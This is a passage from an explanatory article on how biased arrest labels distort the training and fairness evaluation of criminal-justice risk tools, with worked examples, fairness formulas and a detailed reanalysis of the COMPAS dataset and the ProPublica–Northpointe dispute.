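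If the label were accurate, this would be fairly easy to fix. Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest including each person's group in the model, or fitting a separate model for each group. In the example, a model that included the district could learn that three arrests in the first district mean about the same as one in the second.

The fix fails if the label is rearrest for the same kind of offence. If both people continue as before, police will again arrest the first about three times and the second about once. The uncorrected arrest count then predicts the recorded label very well, so the model does not learn to discount the first person's arrests.

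Inputs can still be flawed when the labels are correct. *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness* (Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova, 2024) studies government records in which an unrecorded event looks the same as no event. For example, records of mental health treatment may cover people with public insurance but show a zero for people who paid privately. Similarly, a zero for prior arrests can mean that someone never offended or that the police never caught them.

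These errors affect predictions twice, when researchers fit the model and when they apply it to a new person with an incomplete record. Knowing the correct weight for each input is therefore not enough to make the results fair. In some of the experiments, a model with the true weights produced less fair results than one fitted to the incomplete records. In theory, missing events could narrow the gap between groups, but in real data they usually widened it.

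### Removing people or flipping their labels

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) compares the effects of biased samples and biased labels experimentally. Ceccon and colleagues used seven datasets common in fairness research, including COMPAS. In one set of tests, they removed between 20% and 100% of the disadvantaged group from the training data. In the other, they kept everyone but changed between 20% and 100% of that group's good outcomes to bad ones. They left the test data unchanged and repeated each test ten times.

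Their main measure is the share of people with a good outcome whose outcome the model predicts correctly. The table gives the gap in this share between the two groups, in percentage points. The first six rows are for logistic regression, and the rows for the two sets of medical images are for neural networks. They used one dataset twice, with different groups.

| Dataset and disadvantaged group | Original training data | Whole group removed | 20% of good labels flipped | All good labels flipped |
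|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), women | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| Adult (income), unmarried people | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 |
| COMPAS (rearrest), Black defendants | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
| Crime (violent crime rate), non-White communities | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 |
| Folktables (employment), non-White people | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| German (credit), people aged 25 or under | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 |
| NIH (chest X-rays), women | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
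| Fitzpatrick17k (skin conditions), dark skin | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 |

Removing the whole group significantly widened the gap in two of the eight comparisons and narrowed it in one. Flipping only 20% of the good labels widened it significantly in four, and flipping all of them did so in six. This fits the formal distinction between biased labels and a biased sample. A model trained on flipped labels learns a false relationship between inputs and outcomes, whereas a model trained without one group can still learn the true relationship from the people who remain, if it is much the same in both groups.

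Ceccon and colleagues suggest that when 20% of labels are flipped, it may be better to leave the disadvantaged group out of training. The evidence is weak. Leaving the group out gave a smaller gap in six of the eight comparisons, but in five of those six the difference was smaller than its standard deviation.

The COMPAS results don't follow the general pattern. Flipping Black defendants' good labels left both groups much worse off but did not significantly change the gap between them. A good outcome means no recorded rearrest, so the measure is one minus the false positive rate as defined earlier. With the original data, the model correctly predicted no rearrest for 85% of White and 68% of Black defendants who had none. With 20% of Black defendants' good labels flipped, these rates fell to 76% for White and 55% for Black defendants. With all of those labels flipped, they fell to 22% and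 7%.

The likely explanation is that the other inputs in the COMPAS data reveal race only weakly. Ceccon and colleagues trained a model to guess each person's group from the other inputs. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.69 for race in COMPAS, compared with 0.93 for sex in the Adult data. A model that can't easily tell Black and White defendants apart applies what it learns from false labels to both. Another type of model, a support vector classifier, predicted rearrest for every COMPAS defendant once all the labels were flipped, so the gap between groups was zero, although the predictions were useless.

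The experiment has limited relevance to policing because its COMPAS test set is "unbiased" only in the sense that the researchers added no bias to it. The test set is a random sample of the original dataset, and its label is still recorded rearrest within two years. The results therefore measure how much predictions of Y change when errors are added to the training data, not how well any of the models predicts Y*.

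The flips also change labels in the opposite direction from hidden offences. Changing a Black defendant's label from no rearrest to rearrest is like recording an arrest of someone who did nothing, which raises f. An undetected offence gives a good label to someone who did offend. To imitate unequal drug enforcement, the researchers would have had to change some White offenders' labels from bad to good. For robbery in many places, they would have had to do so more often for Black offenders. The experiment is good evidence that errors concentrated in one group can do more harm than a shortage of people from that group, but it doesn't estimate the effect of hidden drug offences or hidden robberies.

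### When more information makes a prediction worse

Machine learning researchers often give a model every available input, assuming that useless ones won't affect its predictions. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that when the label is biased, this "kitchen sink" approach can make predictions of the true label worse, even though the extra information improves predictions of the recorded label.

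Suppose a simple model uses X, such as past arrests, and a complex model also uses Z, such as the neighbourhood. Both are trained to predict arrest. Write ŷ(X) and ŷ(X, Z) for their predictions. The difference between their average squared errors on the true label is:

E[(ŷ(X, Z) − Y*)²] − E[(ŷ(X) − Y*)²] = E[Var(ŷ(X, Z) | X)] − 2 × E[Cov(ŷ(X, Z), Y* | X)]

If the result is positive, the complex model is worse. The variance term measures how much neighbourhood changes the predictions for people with the same past arrests, and it is never negative. The covariance term measures whether those changes match real differences in offending. With an accurate label, the two terms are equal before the covariance is doubled, so the extra information helps. The simple model is better whenever the covariance is less than half the variance, even if the covariance is positive.

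When Z is a single input with a linear effect, an easier rule applies. Researchers should leave Z out if, among people with the same X, it is associated with the recorded label in one direction and with the true label in the other.

The earlier case of two people with equal arrest records shows how that can happen. Suppose each has three drug arrests, one in the district where police detect 6% of offences and the other in the district where they detect 2%. Three arrests suggest about 50 offences in the first district and about 150 in the second, so the person in the lightly policed district will probably offend more in future. But luck also affects how often people are caught, so the real gap in offending is probably less than threefold. If so, the person in the heavily policed district is more likely to be arrested again, because each offence there is three times as likely to lead to an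 arrest. Adding neighbourhood then raises that person's score, when it should lower it because they will probably offend less.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues first tested this on artificial data in which policing and offending both affect arrests. They set both effects to 0.4 and varied the correlation between policing and offending. When that correlation is zero, their equations give, among people with the same past arrests, a covariance of +0.31 between neighbourhood and future arrests and −0.06 between neighbourhood and future offending. Because the signs are opposite, neighbourhood should be left out of the model. With these settings, the equations imply that the model without neighbourhood remains better until the correlation between policing and offending reaches about 0.38, so neighbourhood can be somewhat related to offending and still make the predictions worse.

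They then used 25,918 real felony arrest cases from a large US county between 2013 and 2019. The simple model predicted rearrest from age and number of past arrests. The complex one also used whether the arrest took place in a police district with a disproportionately high number of arrests. Because nobody knows who really offended again, they simulated it with this formula:

P(Y* = 1) = logistic(−1 − age/100 + (past arrests)/2 + ρZ)

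The logistic function turns any number into a probability. Z is 1 for a high-arrest district and 0 elsewhere, and ρ is the assumed link between district and offending. Under the formula, a 30-year-old with two past arrests has a 43% chance of offending again if they are outside the high-arrest districts. In a high-arrest district, the same person's chance is 21% if ρ is −1 and 67% if ρ is +1.

The simple model was better at ranking people by true risk when ρ was negative, and the complex model was better when ρ was sufficiently positive. The arrest records can't show which value is right. A district may have many arrests because it has many officers, more crime, or both, and each explanation suggests a different ρ. The test shows that the choice of inputs depends on an assumption about offending, not that neighbourhood should be left out in that county.

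Healthcare data provide a more direct test, because they include a better measure of the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict patients' medical costs, a common stand-in for medical need. One used 150 inputs, and the other used 128, leaving out past costs and demographic information. At every programme size they examined, the smaller model selected more patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year. It also selected more Black patients, whose costs tend to understate their needs because they have less access to care.

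### When neighbourhood should stay in

Neighbourhood is useful for predicting arrests, for example to plan how many people a jail will hold, and label bias doesn't matter for that purpose. A model that predicts offending should include neighbourhood if people in some neighbourhoods offend sufficiently more often than people elsewhere with the same age and record. It should also include neighbourhood if the gap between the recorded and true labels is independent random noise. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove in an appendix that more information then helps, or at least does no harm. The evidence on drug arrests and violent crime gives little reason to expect such random errors in police data.

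For victim-reported offences, the error can be in the opposite direction. In a city like Memphis, where few assaults lead to an arrest, someone with one recorded assault has probably committed more assaults than someone with the same record in a city where more assaults do. But the person in Memphis may be less likely to be arrested again, so a model that includes the city could lower that person's risk score when it should raise it. The city should therefore still stay out of the model unless its link to offending is strong enough. A label for any rearrest combines drug offences and assaults, which makes the net effect of a place hard to predict.

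Mikhaeil and colleagues argue that researchers can do better than dropping neighbourhood if they know enough about how arrests come about. They keep neighbourhood in the model, treat offending as unobserved, and model neighbourhood's effect on offending separately from its effect on arrest. On the same artificial data, their model predicted offending better than either the simple or the complex model. Its errors were also unrelated to neighbourhood, while the errors of both other models varied systematically with where people lived. Leaving neighbourhood out can therefore improve accuracy but still produce errors that differ between neighbourhoods.

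The same approach worked on real health data. About 29% of Americans with diabetes but no health insurance are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with insurance, so the detection rates are 0.71 and 0.84. When the model used these rates, its predictions closely matched those of a model trained on blood tests. There is no comparable test for undetected crime. For arrests, the method needs a good prior estimate of how neighbourhood relates to offending. If that estimate is wrong, the errors again vary with where people live.

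## What biased labels do to each fairness measure

Researchers could check the diabetes model against blood tests, but studies of risk assessment tools usually rely on rearrest or a new conviction. *Man and machine* (2026) warns that biased data can distort a tool's evaluation in the same way as its training. The distortion differs for each fairness measure and can be calculated exactly with some simplifying assumptions.

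### One tool and two groups

Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, one heavily policed and one lightly policed. In each group, 400 people offend and 600 don't. A risk assessment tool flags 60% of the offenders (240 people) and 20% of everyone else (120 people) in each group as high risk. Measured against who actually offended, the tool performs equally well for both groups.

Suppose the police catch 75% of offenders in the heavily policed group and 50% in the lightly policed group. Their chance of catching an offender doesn't depend on whether the tool flagged that person, and they never arrest innocent people.

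The dataset then shows 300 offenders in the heavily policed group, 180 of whom the tool flagged. The tool also flagged 180 people in this group who have no arrest on record, 60 of whom offended. In the lightly policed group, the dataset shows 200 offenders, 120 of whom the tool flagged. The tool also flagged 240 people in this group who have no arrest on record, 120 of whom offended.

| Measure | True value, both groups | Recorded value, heavily policed group | Recorded value, lightly policed group |
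|---|---|---|---|
| Share labelled as offending | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| True positive rate | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.257 | 0.30 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.667 | 0.50 | 0.333 |
| Accuracy (share of people rated correctly) | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Share rated high risk (demographic parity) | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

A researcher with only the arrest records would think the tool worked worse for the lightly policed group, because two thirds of the people it flagged there look like false alarms, compared with half in the heavily policed group. The true share is one third in both groups.

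If the police miss offenders of one race more often, the records would exaggerate the tool's false alarms among defendants of that race. The police seem to miss White offenders more often for most drug offences, but they missed Black offenders more often for reported robberies and assaults in the 16-state data.

### The rules behind the numbers

In the formulas below, an asterisk marks a measure calculated from true labels, and p is the share of a group that offends. Fogliato and colleagues derive equivalent rules for the error rates and positive predictive value in the supplement to their 2020 paper.

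The rule for positive predictive value is the simplest. A flagged person counts as a success in the records only if that person offended and the police made an arrest, so:

PPV = d × PPV*

The recorded value is the true value multiplied by d, so it can never be higher than d. In the example, the recorded value is 0.75 × 0.667 = 0.50 for the heavily policed group and 0.5 × 0.667 = 0.333 for the lightly policed group. Even a perfect tool, which flags every offender and nobody else, would have recorded values of 0.75 and 0.50, and would look unfair to the lightly policed group.

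The true positive rate doesn't change:

TPR = TPR*

The police miss 100 offenders in the heavily policed group, and the tool flagged 60 of them. That leaves 180 flagged offenders among the 300 with an arrest on record, which is still 60%. Those 300 are in effect a random sample of all offenders in their group. Machine learning researchers call such labels "selected completely at random". According to *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018), this is the most common assumption about how positive cases get their labels when some have none.

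The false positive rate is harder, because the people recorded as not offending are a mixture of real non-offenders and hidden offenders. Write u for the hidden offenders' share of that mixture:

u = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

FPR = (1 − u) × FPR* + u × TPR*

In the heavily policed group, 100 of the 700 people with no arrest are hidden offenders, so u is 0.143 and the recorded false positive rate is 0.857 × 0.20 + 0.143 × 0.60, or 0.257. In the lightly policed group, 200 of the 800 people with no arrest are hidden offenders, so u is 0.25 and the recorded rate is 0.30. The recorded false positive rate is too high for any tool that flags offenders more often than non-offenders, and the error grows with u.

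Because u also depends on p, equal policing doesn't guarantee a fair comparison of false positive rates. Brown and Dai note that most research on label bias assumes, as this example does, that the groups truly offend at the same rate. If instead 40% of one group and 20% of another offended, and the police caught 75% of offenders in both, the same tool's recorded false positive rates would be 0.257 and 0.224. The gap in its recorded positive predictive values, however, would reflect a real gap.

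False positive rates also depend on who is in the data. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* points out that a group's rate falls when the number of people who don't reoffend rises but the number of them detained stays the same. If the police began arresting many low-risk people from one group for minor offences, that group's false positive rate could fall even though the tool's results for everyone else hadn't changed.

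### Calibration, accuracy and demographic parity

Calibration follows the same rule as positive predictive value, applied at each score. If 80% of people with a score of 9 in each group offend, the recorded rates are 60% in the heavily policed group and 40% in the lightly policed one. The tool is equally calibrated for actual offending, but in the records it appears to overestimate the lightly policed group's risk.

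The opposite mistake, passing a tool that is miscalibrated for offending, may be more common because developers train tools on arrests. Suppose 30% of the people with a score of 5 in each group have a new arrest, so the tool passes the test. If 75% of offenders are arrested in the heavily policed group and 50% in the lightly policed group, the share who offended is 40% in the first group (0.30 / 0.75) and 60% in the second (0.30 / 0.5). In a simulation in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), a predictor stayed calibrated to a biased label at every level of bias shown.

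Accuracy can move in either direction. When the tool flags a hidden offender, it is right but the records count an error. When it fails to flag one, it is wrong but the records count a success. The net effect is:

recorded accuracy = true accuracy − p(1 − d)(2 × TPR* − 1)

A tool that flags more than half of all offenders therefore looks less accurate than it is, and one that flags fewer than half looks more accurate than it is. This can lead a researcher to choose a useless model. A rule that flagged nobody would be right about 60% of people in each group, below the tool's 72%. But on the recorded labels it would score 70% in the heavily policed group, the same as the tool, and 80% in the lightly policed group, where the tool scores 68%.

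The AUC, another common performance measure, is the chance that a tool ranks a random offender above a random non-offender, with ties counted as half. Hidden offenders move the recorded AUC towards 0.5, the value for guessing. Here the true AUC is 0.70 in both groups, but the recorded AUC is 0.67 for the heavily policed group and 0.65 for the lightly policed one.

Label bias doesn't affect the measurement of demographic parity, which uses no labels. The tool flags 360 people in each group, regardless of whom the police arrest. Training on biased labels can change whom a tool flags, but a researcher can still count the flags correctly. The measure also doesn't account for errors, so a tool that flagged 360 people at random in each group would satisfy it. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) calls demographic parity difficult to justify for predicting reoffending and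 leaves it out of the analysis.

### A conflict that policing creates

Chouldechova's paper is best known for showing that some fairness measures conflict. Write b for the share of a group labelled as offending. The measures are then tied together by an equation:

FPR = [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

If b differs between two groups, a tool with equal positive predictive values can't also have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, unless all or none of the people it flags are labelled as offending. Many people concluded from such results that unequal error rates are unavoidable because groups offend at different rates.

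The equation holds for both true and recorded labels, as long as every term uses the same kind of label. In the example, when b is measured by offenders, it is 0.40 in both groups, and all three fairness measures are equal across the groups. When b is measured by arrests, it is 0.30 in the heavily policed group and 0.20 in the lightly policed group. A researcher would then see a conflict between fairness measures caused entirely by unequal policing. Chouldechova warns that fairness assessments may mislead if the police catch offenders at different rates in different groups.

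### The harm in equalising the record

Suppose a court asks the developer to make the recorded positive predictive values equal. Raising the lightly policed group's value to 0.50 would require a true value of 0.50 / 0.5 = 1. Everyone the tool flagged in that group would have to be an offender, while a third of those flagged in the heavily policed group would still not be offenders. No tool could reach a target of 0.55 in the lightly policed group.

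The developer could instead lower the heavily policed group's value to 0.333. If the tool still flagged 240 offenders in that group, it would also have to flag 300 people who did not offend, up from 120.

Equalising the recorded false positive rates has a similar but less harmful effect. To bring the lightly policed group's rate down to 0.257 while still flagging 60% of its offenders, the tool would have to flag about 86 non-offenders in that group instead of 120. Non-offenders in the heavily policed group would then be 1.4 times as likely to be flagged as those in the lightly policed group.

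Chouldechova also applies such rates to a simple sentencing policy, in which people rated high risk get the maximum sentence and everyone else gets the minimum. If the maximum is 12 months longer than the minimum, the average extra sentence for people in a group who did not reoffend is 12 months multiplied by the group's false positive rate. Calculated from the records, the average would be 3.1 extra months in the heavily policed group and 3.6 in the lightly policed group. The true average is 2.4 months in both.

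### When detection varies within a group

So far, we have assumed that the police are equally likely to catch every offender in a group. Suppose instead that half of the heavily policed group's 400 offenders live in areas where the police catch 90% of offenders, and half in areas where they catch 60%. The tool flags 80% of offenders in the first set of areas and 40% in the second. Overall, the police still catch 75% of the group's offenders and the tool still flags 60%.

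| | Detection rate 0.9 | Detection rate 0.6 | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offenders | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Offenders flagged | 160 | 80 | 240 |
| Offenders caught | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Offenders flagged and caught | 144 | 48 | 192 |

The recorded true positive rate is now 192 out of 300, or 0.64. If nothing changes in the lightly policed group, the two groups' recorded rates differ by four percentage points even though their actual rates are equal. If the tool had instead flagged 40% of offenders where detection was high and 80% where it was low, the recorded rate would have been 0.56.

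The general rule is:

TPR = TPR* × (detection rate among flagged offenders / detection rate among all offenders)

In the example, the police caught 192 of the 240 flagged offenders, so the rule gives a measured true positive rate of 0.60 × (0.80 / 0.75) = 0.64. The measured rate is correct whenever the police catch flagged offenders as often as other offenders in the same group. Detection can vary from street to street, as long as the variation is unrelated to the tool's ratings. Even when it is related, the measured rates can still show correctly whether two groups have equal true positive rates, if the ratio in brackets is the same for both groups.

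An offender's score is probably connected to their chance of being caught. Heavy policing and frequent offending both lengthen a person's arrest record, which raises the score, and both make an offender more likely to be caught next time. Both therefore make the recorded true positive rate too high.

Fogliato and colleagues point out that the true rate is higher than the recorded one only if hidden offenders have better odds of being flagged than offenders with an arrest on record. They think this is unlikely in practice. In the example, the tool flagged 48 of the 100 hidden offenders (48%) and 192 of the 300 with an arrest on record (64%).

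For victim-reported offences, however, a tool's recorded true positive rate could be too low. In a city where officers make many drug arrests but solve few robberies, a robber may have a long arrest record and a high risk score but little chance of being caught for the next robbery. If the label is violent rearrest, the tool could then flag offenders most often where the police are least likely to catch them.

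### How often does the tool flag hidden offenders?

Since every offender is either caught or hidden, another way to write the true rate is:

TPR* = d × TPR + (1 − d) × h

Here h is the share of hidden offenders whom the tool flags. A dataset of arrests contains no information about h, so researchers have to assume a value or calculate bounds that cover every possible value. If the detection rate is constant, h equals the recorded true positive rate.

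*Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2020) in effect assumes instead that the tool flags hidden offenders only as often as it flags everyone else with no arrest on record. If there are also no wrongful arrests, then the recorded false positive rate is correct and the recorded true positive rate is too high. In the original example, the paper's formula would give true positive rates of 0.51 for the heavily policed group and 0.45 for the lightly policed group, when both are really 0.60.

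Wang and colleagues justify this step by saying that the model learned only from recorded labels. But a model rates people by characteristics such as age and past arrests, which may be related to offending whether or not the police make an arrest. The step also conflicts with their own assumption that label errors are unrelated to a person's characteristics once the group and true label are known. Under that assumption, a tool flags offenders the police missed as often as those they caught.

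Their main conclusion, that equal error rates on the record can hide a true gap, doesn't depend on this step. If the detection rate is constant within each group but differs between groups, the hidden gap is in the false positive rates instead of the true positive rates. For many tools, h probably lies between the values the two assumptions give. In the example with two kinds of area, the tool flags 48% of the hidden offenders, compared with 64% of the offenders on record and 24% of all the people with no arrest.

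### Wrongful arrests

Wrongful arrests distort the recorded true positive rate even when detection is constant. Suppose the police also arrest 5% of the 600 non-offenders in the heavily policed group, regardless of the tool's ratings. That adds 30 people to the recorded offenders, of whom the tool flagged only 6. The recorded true positive rate falls from 0.60 to 0.56 (186 of 330), while the positive predictive value rises from 0.50 to 0.52 because those 6 false positives now count as correct predictions. If the police mostly make wrongful arrests among people with long records, whom the tool tends to flag, the true positive rate can rise instead. It would have risen to 0.64 if the tool had flagged all 30. Of these three measures, only the false positive rate would stay accurate if the police caught every offender and the wrongful arrests were unrelated to the ratings.

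### The same pattern in lending and income data

Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, reach matching results for models trained on biased labels. They study a firm, such as a lender, that accepts people whose score is above a threshold. The firm's data wrongly label some qualified members of a disadvantaged group as unqualified. At every score, the estimated chance that a member of that group is qualified equals the true chance times a constant, which plays the same role as d. The algebra depends only on which label goes missing, so it is the same even though being qualified is good for the applicant and being labelled an offender is not.

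Liao and Naghizadeh prove that if the firm equalises selection rates or true positive rates on the biased data, those rates stay equal when it applies its rule to accurate data, but equalised false positive rates don't. They also consider the opposite error, in which unqualified members of the advantaged group are labelled as qualified. Selection rates and false positive rates then stay equal, but true positive rates generally don't.

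Even when a measure survives in this sense, biased labels can still lead to wrong decisions. Missing labels in one group raise the threshold for both groups, because the fairness requirement links the two thresholds. The lender then turns away people it should have accepted, including members of the group with accurate labels. A risk assessment tool would similarly flag fewer people in both groups because the police had missed offenders in one of them. When few members of the affected group are qualified, small errors move its threshold more under demographic parity than under equal true positive rates.

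The researchers tested the theory on American credit scores, treating the recorded repayment rates as true and then lowering the rates for Black borrowers in the training data. Selection rates and true positive rates stayed nearly equal, but the gap in false positive rates grew from less than 0.01 to about 0.04. Tests on the Adult income data and German credit data mostly agreed with the theory, except that true positive rates in the German data stayed nearly equal even though the researchers had relabelled unqualified older people as qualified. There were few such people, and the true positive rates were already close to their maximum.

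When labels are wrong in both directions, even the best possible model for the true labels can fail a test that requires equal error rates on the recorded labels. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) gives a case in which 40% of the majority group's labels are wrong. The best model fails the test because its true positive rate on the recorded labels is only 0.6 in that group and differs in a minority group with a different share of wrong labels.

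### Measured against accurate labels

Researchers who have both accurate and biased labels can measure the distortion directly. Two studies did this for image segmentation, in which a model outlines objects in a picture, and found errors in opposite directions. In one experiment in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, raising the share of corrupted labels from 50% to 75% shrank the apparent gap between groups from 11.4 to 10.0 percentage points, while the true gap grew from 5.5 to 17.0. In *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025), biased labels exaggerated the disparity between age groups, raising one measure of it from 0.080 to 0.106. A small gap on biased labels therefore doesn't prove that the true gap is small, and a large gap may be partly due to the labels.

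Criminal justice has no accurate labels for offending. *Man and machine* recommends trusting studies more when their outcomes depend less on police resources, such as whether a defendant appears in court or complies with parole conditions. Courts record missed hearings themselves, so they should detect nearly all of them in every group. Parole violations are measured less reliably, because officers find more violations among people they supervise more closely. A tool that predicts court attendance equally well for two groups may also still predict crime better for one than for the other.

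## The COMPAS data as a fairness benchmark

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, reported that the tool wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely to reoffend almost twice as often as White defendants. ProPublica put its data online, and researchers have used them to test fairness corrections since. The outcome in the data is a recorded arrest, so it has the same weaknesses as every label that depends on the police.

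### Who is in the file and which arrests count

ProPublica chose Broward County, Florida, because it is large, used COMPAS in pretrial release decisions, and is in a state with strong open-records laws (*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*). The sheriff's office supplied scores for all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014, and ProPublica kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. The journalists then downloaded about 80,000 criminal records, up to 1 April 2016, from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. After further exclusions, the two-year recidivism file has 7,214 people, including 3,696 Black and 2,454 White defendants. Many researchers use a smaller version with 6,172 people.

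In the COMPAS data, a person counts as a recidivist if they were arrested again within two years. ProPublica counted criminal offences that led to a jail booking and took place after the crime that led to the person's COMPAS score. It excluded traffic tickets, some breaches of municipal ordinances, arrests for missing a court hearing, and later charges for older crimes. It included misdemeanours, and Angwin and colleagues give the example of driving with an expired licence, an offence that police discover themselves.

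A separate label for violent recidivism covers murder, manslaughter, rape, robbery and aggravated assault, which are mostly victim-reported. ProPublica counted 2,809 recidivists of any kind among the 6,172 people in the smaller file, but only 652 violent recidivists in a similar sample of 4,020.

### Two readings of the same arrests

COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. Northpointe calls scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica counted a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend. The table gives its results for the larger file.

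| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low score, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Medium or high score, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low score, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Medium or high score, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Share with a new arrest | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its charge of bias on the false positive and false negative rates. Northpointe, now called equivant, pointed to the last row. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* holds that the "correct classification statistics" show no bias against Black defendants and that the scales are equally accurate for both races. The company also said ProPublica's error rates were of no practical use to people working in the courts. ProPublica reviewed these arguments and stood by its findings.

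Each side's measure is reasonable. A judge who sees a high score doesn't yet know what the defendant will do, so needs the positive predictive value. A defendant who will not reoffend has more reason to care about the false positive rate.

Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also defended the tool in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They applied standards from educational and psychological testing, under which a test is unbiased if a given score predicts the same outcome in each group. Among 5,278 Black and White defendants, recorded rearrest rates were similar at each risk level: 35% for Black defendants and 29% for White defendants with low scores, 56% and 53% with medium scores, and 75% and 73% with high scores. The AUC was 0.70 for Black defendants and 0.69 for White defendants. Adding race to a model that already included the score, age and sex did not significantly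 improve its predictions.

Flores and colleagues also objected that Northpointe had designed the recidivism scales for people on probation or parole, not for defendants awaiting trial, and that ProPublica should not have merged the medium and high categories. The first objection is a fair criticism of both the study and Broward County's use of the tool. The second makes less difference than it seems. When Flores and colleagues counted only high scores as predictions of recidivism, the false positive rates fell to 14% for Black defendants and 5% for White ones, but the ratio between them grew from about two to almost three.

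Chouldechova found that, among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a medium or high COMPAS score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White ones. After adjusting for age, sex, number of prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high, so differences in criminal history don't fully explain the gap.

Both sides used rearrest as the outcome. ProPublica treated everyone without a new arrest as someone who had not reoffended. Flores and colleagues acknowledged that rearrest rates reflect the justice system as well as defendants' behaviour, but still concluded that the racial difference in average scores mostly reflected true differences in the likelihood of recidivism. Neither analysis estimated how many people in the data had reoffended without being arrested. The true gap in false positive rates would tend to be wider than ProPublica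 reported if the police in Broward County missed White offenders more often, and narrower if they missed Black offenders more often.

### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova's equation, which relates the false positive rate to the share of a group labelled as offending, explains why the two sides could use the same data and disagree. With recorded rearrest rates of 51% and 39%, a tool with equal positive predictive values must have unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates, or both. Chouldechova calculates that if the positive predictive value for Black defendants were 59%, the same as for White defendants, their false negative rate would have to rise from 28% to about 70% for the false positive rates to match.

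Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They set three conditions. First, the scores should be calibrated within each group, so that 60% of the people with a score of 0.6, for example, turn out to be positive cases. This is stricter than requiring equal rates at each score. Second, positive cases should have the same average score in both groups. Third, the same should hold for negative cases.

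A short calculation shows the conflict. Let p be the share of a group who are positive cases, y their average score, and x the average score of everyone else. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to p, so:

p × y + (1 − p) × x = p

x = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − y)

If x and y are the same in both groups but p differs, the second line can hold for both groups only when y = 1 and x = 0, which means the tool predicts perfectly. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a tool can nearly meet all three conditions only if the groups' rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect.

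*On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out that a score can be calibrated in both groups and have the same AUC in both, even when their base rates differ. The theorem does not rule this out, and COMPAS comes close to it when measured against recorded arrests.

The proof works for any yes-or-no label. Kleinberg and colleagues use future arrest as their example of a positive case, and describe the label as the correct answer that the tool is meant to estimate. With p taken from arrests, the theorem shows that no imperfect tool could meet all three conditions for predicting arrests in Broward County. To apply it to offending, we would need the share of each group that offended. Unequal detection could have created the 12-point gap between the recorded rates, exaggerated a smaller gap in offending, or hidden part of a larger one.

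### Faults with other causes

The COMPAS file has several faults that would remain even if the police caught every offender. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found the best documented one by plotting the dates when defendants were scored. The criminal records ended on 1 April 2016, so nobody scored after 1 April 2014 had a full two years of follow-up. ProPublica correctly removed these defendants if they had no new arrest, but kept them if they had one. As a result, the file wrongly includes 998 recidivists.

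Removing them lowers the overall rearrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The rate falls from 51% to 43% for Black defendants and from 39% to 30% for White defendants. The positive predictive value falls from 63% to 55% for Black defendants and from 59% to 49% for White defendants. The false positive rates don't change, because they depend only on people without a new arrest, and the false negative rates barely change. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds. Northpointe's defence looks slightly weaker, since the gap in positive predictive values grows from four points to six.

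This is sampling bias. The 998 people did have new arrests, but the file omits the people scored in the same months who had none. Anyone can fix this error in a few minutes because the file includes the date of each score, but no column identifies people who reoffended without being arrested. Neither Northpointe nor Flores and colleagues noticed the error when they reanalysed the data. The uncorrected figures are still in use. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, the 2025 experiment with flipped labels, reports rearrest rates of 39% and 52%, which match those in the uncorrected file.

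Some labels are wrong because of clerical errors. ProPublica checked a random sample of 400 cases and found that 3.75% had a mismatch between the score and the criminal records, usually because of a misspelt name or a wrong date of birth. A mismatch can hide a real arrest or attach someone else's arrest to a person who had none. Mismatches would bias a comparison between races only if they were more common for one race.

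The race codes are also unreliable. They come from the sheriff's office, which treats Hispanic as a race, although the US census treats it as an ethnicity that people of any race can have. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) notes that the file has no category for Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders. It also cites a study of other criminal justice data in which officers recorded race inconsistently for everyone except people designated as Black. Such errors put people in the wrong group, which is a separate problem from errors in the outcome labels.

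Finally, the file lacks outcomes for the time people spent in custody. ProPublica tried to count only time out of custody, but it could not observe what people would have done if a judge had released them sooner. The scores may have made this worse, since the county used them to decide whom to release. If judges detained people with high scores for longer, the scores reduced the time in which those people could reoffend.

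### No one has measured offending in Broward County

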